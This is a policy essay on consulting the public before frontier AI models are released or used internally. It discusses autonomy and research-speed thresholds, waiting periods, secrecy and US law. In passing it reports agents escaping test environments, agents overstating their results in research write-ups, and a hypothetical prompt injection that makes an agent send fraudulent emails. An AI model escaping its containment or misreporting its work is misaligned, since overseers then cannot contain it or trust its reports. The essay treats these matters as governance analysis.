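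The essay's proposal gives the public no opportunity to comment. A good place for one would be the decision about which risks are "unacceptable", which no test can settle. The proposal also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Publishing the evidence, inviting comments and giving reasons would provide some protection, because officials would find it harder to block one company's model and approve a rival's equally dangerous one.

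In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published without a named author or organisation, proposed grading AI models the way the United States grades nuclear facilities and dangerous microbes. Scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. They would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the level.

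A published scale would suit a consultation rule. Officials could consult the public once when they drew up the levels and again each time a model was about to become the first to reach a new level, which would keep the number of consultations small. The scale would also let people see the thresholds, unlike the government's classified benchmark for cyber abilities. But the document mentions no role for the public in setting or applying the levels. The comparison with nuclear facilities is also limited, because inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building contains, whereas a model's level would depend on tests that might miss something, and the level could change when somebody connected the model to a new tool.

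By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to require evaluations and allow dangerous models to be blocked: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act might have prevented a state from requiring consultation, and the revised version removes that obstacle.

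A power to block models would also address Sexton's complaint that, under the July bill, nobody had to make a decision before a model reached the public. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require approval before every release of an advanced model. That would give officials a definite point at which to publish the test results and ask for comments. But Congress would have to write the public's right to comment on licences into the act.

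## Autonomy as a trigger

Tests for biological weapons mostly measure how much a model can help a person. Lawmakers could also require consultation when a model is highly autonomous, meaning that it can carry out long and complex tasks without human direction. Autonomy matters because an autonomous system can do harm that nobody asked for, and because it can do AI research, which would bring more powerful models sooner.

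### Able and allowed

An AI system's training determines what it can do alone, but the people who run it decide which accounts and tools it may use and when it must ask for approval. Similarly, a new employee may be able to manage the company's bank account and still need a signature for small purchases.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), a Dot can browse the web on its own initiative, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects.

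Suppose a customer who has been using a model in a chat window connects it to an email account and a credit card. Before, the model could draft a message cancelling a hotel booking, but the customer had to send it. Now the model can send the message, book another hotel and pay. It has more autonomy in use but is no more capable, so its test scores stay the same and no trigger based on capability would fire.

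Consultation would be excessive for most permissions like these. The customer chose to grant them and bears much of the harm from a mistake. Other people face some risk, since an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that make the agent send fraudulent emails to the customer's friends, but fraud laws already cover that. Customers also grant permissions one at a time after the release, so no point in the process is well suited to consultation.

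Some permissions, such as letting an agent run part of a power grid with nobody checking its decisions, could expose outsiders to much worse harm than others. The public could help decide in advance which actions always need a person's approval. A developer would then have to consult the public before selling an agent that could take any of those actions without approval, even if the underlying model was a year old.

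Withholding permissions is only a partial safeguard, since agents at several companies got out of their test environments in 2026. A rule therefore also needs a measure of what a model could do without restrictions.

### Measuring autonomy in human working time

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped to introduce at METR. It is the length of task, by human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

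success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, three-hour tasks 80% of the time and 48-hour tasks 20% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which would be three hours in this example. If b were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only 45 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours. A rule would have to specify which horizon it uses.

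METR (2026) explained in January that a 12-hour time horizon refers to the human labour a model can replace, not to how long the model can work alone, and that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed.

In early 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By the end of the year, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

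These estimates are very uncertain. The table shows whether each model would have triggered a threshold of one eight-hour working day, depending on how the rule treats METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| The trigger fires if | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate is above 8 hours | No (4 hours 49 minutes) | Yes (about 12 hours) |
| The whole interval is above 8 hours | No (starts at 1 hour 49 minutes) | No (starts at 5.3 hours) |
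| Any of the interval is above 8 hours | Yes (ends at 20 hours 25 minutes) | Yes (ends at 66 hours) |

So the same threshold would have required consultation on both models, on the second only, or on neither. The third wording resembles a rule that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out a danger. Such a rule makes sense for a biological weapon, but a working day of programming is not dangerous in itself, so the central estimate is probably good enough here.

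Neither model would have reached a threshold of one working month, or about 160 hours, under any of these wordings. METR could hardly have measured a month at the time. METR (2026) noted in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Reasonable alternatives to its choice of curve also gave recent models shorter 50% horizons.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before this update. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to one month by about May 2027. Starting from the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval gives July 2026 and the autumn of 2027, so officials might not be able to tell to within a year when the trigger should have fired.

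In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a time horizon of weeks in programming and still be a poor judge of which project to start.

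The time horizon is useful for public consultation because anyone can understand "a month of a programmer's work". A trigger based on it would also not require consultation very often, since a horizon that doubles every four months takes about 17 months to grow from a day to a month. But a long horizon does not show that a model endangers anyone. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping alone puts few outsiders at risk, while one that can do a month of hacking might endanger thousands. Officials could use the time horizon to decide which models to test and how long the cyber tests should run, then use the test results to decide whether to require consultation.

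### AI that does AI research

A model that can do AI research needs a separate threshold, because much of the danger comes from the models it helps to build. Researchers call the process of AI improving AI recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Amodei named it as his first concern and wrote that it had been driving much faster progress since roughly that summer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's next essay, divides it into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI. In the second, where Parekh places the industry, AI does most of the work under supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved.

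OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

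The 46% figure is close to the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon, so the agents' horizon on OpenAI's own research was perhaps two or three hours. That is much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 on its software tasks eight months earlier. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that a horizon measured on one kind of work should not be applied to another. The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, the figure could stay the same even as the agents automated more of the research. A trigger based on this figure would therefore need a fixed set of tasks.

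Epoch AI tested a harder part of the job by asking models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

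These results suggest that in October 2026 AI could do many of the tasks in a research project but could not yet replace the researcher who comes up with the main idea. However, the test covered only one invention, and such a test stops being valid once the answer enters the training data. The agents also overstated their achievements in their write-ups, so officials could not rely on a model's own account of its research to decide whether it had crossed a threshold.

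### The companies' research thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also applies its High and Critical levels to self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign would come too late to trigger consultation, because the company would already have had several months of extremely fast progress.

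Anthropic's threshold is a dramatic acceleration of its research, and its 2026 statements show how hard this is to measure. In the public version of an August report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

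METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. By the end of November, Anthropic had said it met its threshold.

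If a rule required consultation only at a factor of two or more, the outcome would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty. A rule that required consultation whenever the company could not rule out a factor of two would have applied in August. Even a 60-day consultation starting at the end of that month would have finished before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The more cautious wording is better in this case, because if the other rule wrongly failed to require consultation, the public would learn of the acceleration only after several more months of it.

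### Amodei's speed limit

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
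3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

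The waiting period limits the pace of development. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds another, without anybody understanding what is happening. He does not want to forbid companies from using AI to filter data and speed up calculations, as they have done for years.

Anthropic has already adopted an experimental 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security research. It also postponed pre-training its next models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

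Critics think these measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more favourable to waiting periods, though not to their length. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. All these figures are very uncertain.

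Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could therefore avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had to wait.

### Why a trigger at release is too late

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, starts using it to design the next one in April, and plans to release it in July. People consulted in June would be commenting on a model whose most important effect had already begun. The gap between internal use and release can also grow. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but planned to keep using new models for research after its 14-day wait.

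A trigger for this kind of danger therefore has to apply before internal use. A company must run a model to learn what it can do, and Amodei's waiting period allows for this. The company could test the model and study its safety from the first day, and would only have to wait before using it to improve other models.

A 60-day public consultation could also run during the wait, adding little delay if officials answered the comments quickly. Anthropic's 14 days would be too short even for the NIH's 15-day notice. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined process, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science, so officials should at least explain them.

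A consultation during every wait would soon exhaust people's patience. It would be enough to hold one on the general rules for automated research and another when a company first approached full automation. Participants would have to say how much faster they are willing to see AI develop and which decisions in its development a person should always make, but they would not have to judge whether a training method works.

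### Trade secrets

Companies can object that triggering consultation at internal use would expose their most valuable secrets. Competitors can try a released model for themselves, but from a description of how an unreleased model speeds up research, they could learn which methods to copy and when to expect the next product. Publishing that description could also make AI development faster everywhere, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose.

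METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that the conflict is real. To remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a member of the public who doubted the conclusion could not check it.

METR could still publish its main conclusions. It had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. OpenAI published its agents' success rates voluntarily, which suggests that a company can reveal how much of its research AI does without revealing how. People need to know the size of the speed-up, how uncertain it is, and who checks the AI's work. They can form a view on whether to accept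 this without seeing the training code.

People consulted would have to trust whoever had seen the full evidence. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but they give it access to their models, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. A law could let evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the research threshold, and let an official, instead of the company, decide which redactions were justified, so the company could protect its methods without hiding the result that triggered the consultation.

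## Objections from time, rivalry, secrecy and law

Redaction can keep a company's methods out of a consultation, but critics also argue that consultation takes too long and helps rivals who don't consult, that officials can't discuss some dangers in public, and that American law may not allow consultation.

### A calendar for autumn 2026

In his June essay, Amodei described political institutions as very slow and compared them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. A developer may replace a model twice before such an institution has consulted the public about it.

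Some people who want strict AI rules also see public comment as an obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour a licensing agency but worry that it would be too slow. Under the ordinary procedure, a White House office can review a significant draft rule for up to 90 days. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can review the final version for up to 90 more. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. Collecting standard information from companies requires a separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

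Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures, including the comment period. But the comment period takes up only a seventh to a quarter of the 210 to 240 days. Congress could drop the White House reviews, keep a 30-day comment period and still save up to 180 days. Unless the statute explicitly protects the comment period, it might be the first step agencies skip, since a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of their rules without advance notice.

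The timing is tighter for a single release. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google announced the first, Argon, on 30 September. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that it went first to a very limited group of testers, with a focus on cyber defence. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October. Carbon followed on 28 October, at first for selected users, then Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

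The table shows how many days later each model would have come out under different consultation rules. It assumes that a consultation starts when Google announces a model and lasts 45 days, 30 for comments and 15 for answering them. Several consultations can run at once. A standing citizens' panel takes 14 days, including the reply. If a rule has a trigger, the table assumes that Argon meets it, and that any later model must wait until the consultation on Argon ends but needs none of its own. This last assumption is only for illustration, and Argon might not have met a real trigger.

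| Rule | Argon | Carbon | Hydrogen | Neon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult on every release | 32 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 167 |
| Consult when a trigger fires | 32 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 51 |
| Consult once a year on the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a standing panel about every release | 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 43 |
| Ask a standing panel when a trigger fires | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Argon's delays are shorter because the consultation could start during its 13-day preview.

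Consulting on every release would be hard to defend. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, and its main attraction was a lower price. If officials could handle only one consultation at a time, Neon would have come out on 29 March 2027, 131 days late. Three companies releasing models at Google's pace would together need about 90 consultations a year.

An annual consultation delays no release, but if a new danger appears just after one consultation closes, the public has to wait almost a year for a say on it. If the rule took 240 days to make and then stayed in force for a year, officials would also be applying a text they had drafted up to 20 months earlier.

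The standing panel looks best in the table, but it rests on the least tested assumption. Ordinary citizens' assemblies are slow partly because the organisers have to recruit members and teach them the subject. With a standing panel of, say, 50 people chosen by lot to serve for a year, they could do both in advance. After a few months, though, the members would know much more about AI than the public they were supposed to represent, and companies would know whom to lobby. Considering every release would also have been close to a full-time job, keeping the panel busy for 48 of the 63 days from 30 September to 2 December.

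Consulting the public before every release would therefore take too long. If only certain capability increases triggered consultation, a small number of models would be delayed by a few weeks, which could be worth accepting if the danger is serious.

### What the voluntary delays suggest

In November, Anthropic showed that a leading company can tolerate a six-week delay, which is almost as long as the 45-day consultation in the table. According to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. But Anthropic chose the timing and purpose itself, and might be less willing to accept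 a delay that the law imposed just before a launch.

The delay will probably barely slow AI, since Lifland expects it to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Waiting before using new models for research has a larger effect because the wait recurs with each generation of models. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by three and a half to five months.

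A consultation before release would have less effect than either of those waits, because the company could use the finished model for research while people commented. That should reassure anyone who fears that consultation would stop progress, and discourage people from supporting it mainly to slow AI down.

### If rivals do not consult

A country that consults its public may fall behind one that doesn't, and its people may still face the same danger from a foreign model. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, explain that the White House abandoned a 90-day review of new models for a 30-day one because of concerns about competition with China. Companies make the same argument about each other. In February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",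 according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Rivals are fairly close behind the leading American companies. Amodei wrote in November that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. A 45-day delay is about a quarter of that gap.

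A company can keep developing its next model during a consultation, so it mainly loses sales and feedback from users. A later release may also slow some rivals, because they can't train on the new model's answers until they have access to it. The loss is clearest when American companies compete with each other. If one company finishes its model 30 days before another and a single 45-day consultation covers both, they can release their models on the same day. The leader then loses its whole head start, so it will probably lobby hard against the rule.

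Consulting the public at home can be worthwhile even if no other country does so. Until an open-weight model catches up, the American developer and its government largely control who can use a dangerous ability. The public could help decide how to use those months, for example by asking that hospitals get access first so they can find and fix flaws in their software. Ferren, who specialises in cybersecurity, warns that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. School districts and water treatment plants have trouble installing repairs, and researchers have already used open-weight systems to reproduce some of Mythos's methods for finding flaws. A consultation that only delayed a release would therefore achieve little once an equivalent foreign model appeared.

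The objection is much stronger for longer delays. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for the United States to do this alone. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Governments can hold a short consultation without settling this disagreement, but they might have to settle it before giving the public a veto on new models.

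For longer delays, the most promising reply is that countries could verify each other's restraint. Landemore and Tang distinguish the race between countries from the race between companies. American companies and officials oppose binding rules by saying that China would win, so the first race gives companies an excuse for the second. If both governments could see that the other was keeping to an agreed pace, this excuse would be much weaker. Chief executives say they are willing to slow down, and Altman agreed with Amodei's September proposal within hours.

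Consultation would be easier to verify than most limits on AI. A Chinese official could read an American consultation notice, count the days and check whether the model came out early. The official couldn't see whether the company was using the model internally in the meantime. To check that, the two countries would need inspectors or another source of evidence that both trusted. So far they have much less than that, although Amodei mentions American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

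Until there is an agreement, a consultation rule could let officials end a consultation early and publish their reasons if a rival released a model with the same dangerous ability and equally weak safeguards. This would limit the disadvantage of consulting alone, but companies might be tempted to exaggerate what their rivals' models could do.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a simple software repair won't remove them. The companies considered them no immediate threat to the public but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.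 It relies on different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses. Both companies brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the encryption algorithms in which their models found flaws. They had told the US government about the flaws and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. It also describes two government notices from 2 December that are hard to reconcile. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

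The research itself was also in dispute. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing such accounts. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer whom the companies cite in their statement, wanted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

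The companies have good reasons to keep the name of the weak algorithm secret. Naming it would show other capable developers where to look, and many organisations could not replace their encryption for months or years. But secrecy also means that someone who runs a hospital's computers has to decide how urgently to spend money on new encryption without knowing whether the hospital's systems are affected. Bitcoin traders were also uncertain, because the joint statement did not reveal whether the mathematics behind bitcoin was affected. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement and fell back the same day.

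### Consulting people about a secret danger

People often need to know much less about a danger to form a view on it than to exploit it. Suppose a company wants to release a model that can break some widely used encryption. It could announce this, and add that a safe replacement exists and that most hospitals and banks will need about a year to install it. People could then discuss whether the release should wait until the hospitals had switched, without knowing which algorithm is weak.

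This works only if the summary does not reveal the secret. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 scientists led by the physicist Leo Szilard began to withhold some of their research on nuclear fission. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement but got it wrong, so they turned to heavy water and could never get enough of it. Even a summary that said only "graphite works" would have revealed the most important finding. An AI company could face the same problem if its model discovered a surprisingly easy way to make a weapon.

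In such a case, officials could consult a panel of randomly chosen citizens who had passed security checks. The members would see the evidence in private, question the company and the government's experts, and publish as much of their advice as they safely could. They might also state publicly whether they had seen enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

A security-cleared panel would be a poor substitute for an ordinary consultation. The security checks would exclude some people, probably including most foreigners, even though encryption protects them too. Officials would choose much of the evidence, and nobody outside the meetings could correct a mistake. The panel would still include people whose careers do not depend on the company or the NSA, and they might ask why a release could not wait.

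Officials could also keep the evidence secret only for a limited time. For the encryption weaknesses, they might promise to explain their decisions once most important systems had switched. The explanation would come too late to count as consultation, but officials may take more care over their reasons if they know people will eventually read them.

So the need for secrecy can justify withholding methods and sometimes the exact danger, but it rarely justifies hiding that a decision is pending or who will make it. The companies and agencies disclosed that the encryption weaknesses existed and how to fix them, which is much of what a public notice would need. Decisions about whom to warn first should not wait for a consultation, because attackers might find the same weaknesses in the meantime.

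### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. A company could argue that publishing a model is speech, and that compulsory consultation is a prior restraint because it prevents publication until the consultation ends.

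The Supreme Court set a very high bar for prior restraint in 1971, when it refused to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They cite a rare example of such a restraint from 1979, when a district court stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

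Whether any of this applies to a model depends partly on which part of the model the law restricts. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss them, but probably not the weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer uses and that mean almost nothing to a reader. They rely partly on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with Bernstein on the code that people read, but an appeals court declined to extend that protection to the version that only a computer uses. The case does not bind courts today, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

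The text a model writes probably has more protection than its weights. A person who uses a chatbot to write a political leaflet is still speaking, and readers have a right to receive the leaflet. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would give the model speech rights of its own. They work for organisations concerned about AI risk and want the government to be able to restrict releases, so a company's lawyers would probably be less confident than they are that the law allows restrictions on releasing weights.

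Even if a model is speech, a licensing system can be lawful, but it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. Courts also treat a rule more leniently if it does not depend on what the speech expresses, as with a limit on loudspeakers at night. A rule based on testing whether a model helps with biological weapons could lose that leniency, because the result depends on what the model writes. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

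Justifying a restriction in court by a future harm is difficult but possible. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher argue that courts could likewise accept a restriction aimed at preventing future biological attacks, though they might find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative.

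A duty to consult restricts companies less than a licence, because a company can release its model once it has answered the comments. But many people would comment on the model's political opinions, and the company could argue that officials had delayed the release because the public disliked what the model said. The law should therefore allow comments on any subject but let officials extend a delay only because of specific dangerous abilities, and it should set a firm end date. If the law made the company answer the comments, the company might object that the government was forcing it to speak, so officials may have to write the answer.

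These precautions would probably protect a short consultation on a closed model. It is less clear that they would protect one on open weights or academic research, since releasing those looks more like ordinary publication than selling access to a service does. This is a problem for a consultation rule, because consultation before release matters most for open weights.

### Why an agency needs Congress

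If a president or an agency created a consultation rule without Congress, courts might strike it down. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not push power companies from coal to other sources of energy without "clear congressional authorization", because the change was so important to the economy. In 2024, the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Mark and Scher are certain that courts would treat the licensing of AI models as similarly important, and they find no existing agency with the power to do it. The 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and using it to hold back a model would go well beyond that purpose.

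Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* also argues that the White House could not lawfully have made the June 2026 order's review of frontier models compulsory without a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt immediately. The government could still pressure companies in other ways, as it did when it restricted Fable 5 and limited the preview of GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that this amounted to a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. A statute would take longer to create, but it would give companies a known rule and the public a right that a president could not quietly withdraw.

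The statute would have to make clear that the agency may delay a release, for how long and on what grounds. It need not list every dangerous ability, and would leave the agency to set the thresholds. Courts can also strike down agency decisions that ignore important evidence or lack a good explanation. Consultation could make a decision easier to defend, since the agency would already have published its evidence and answered the main objections.

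Europe has fewer of these problems. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for aims such as public safety. It also lets governments license broadcasters. European judges examine prior restraints very carefully but do not presume them unlawful. A company could still argue that a long delay was out of proportion to the danger. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market. But the Commission could not use guidelines to add a duty to consult the public, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the act.
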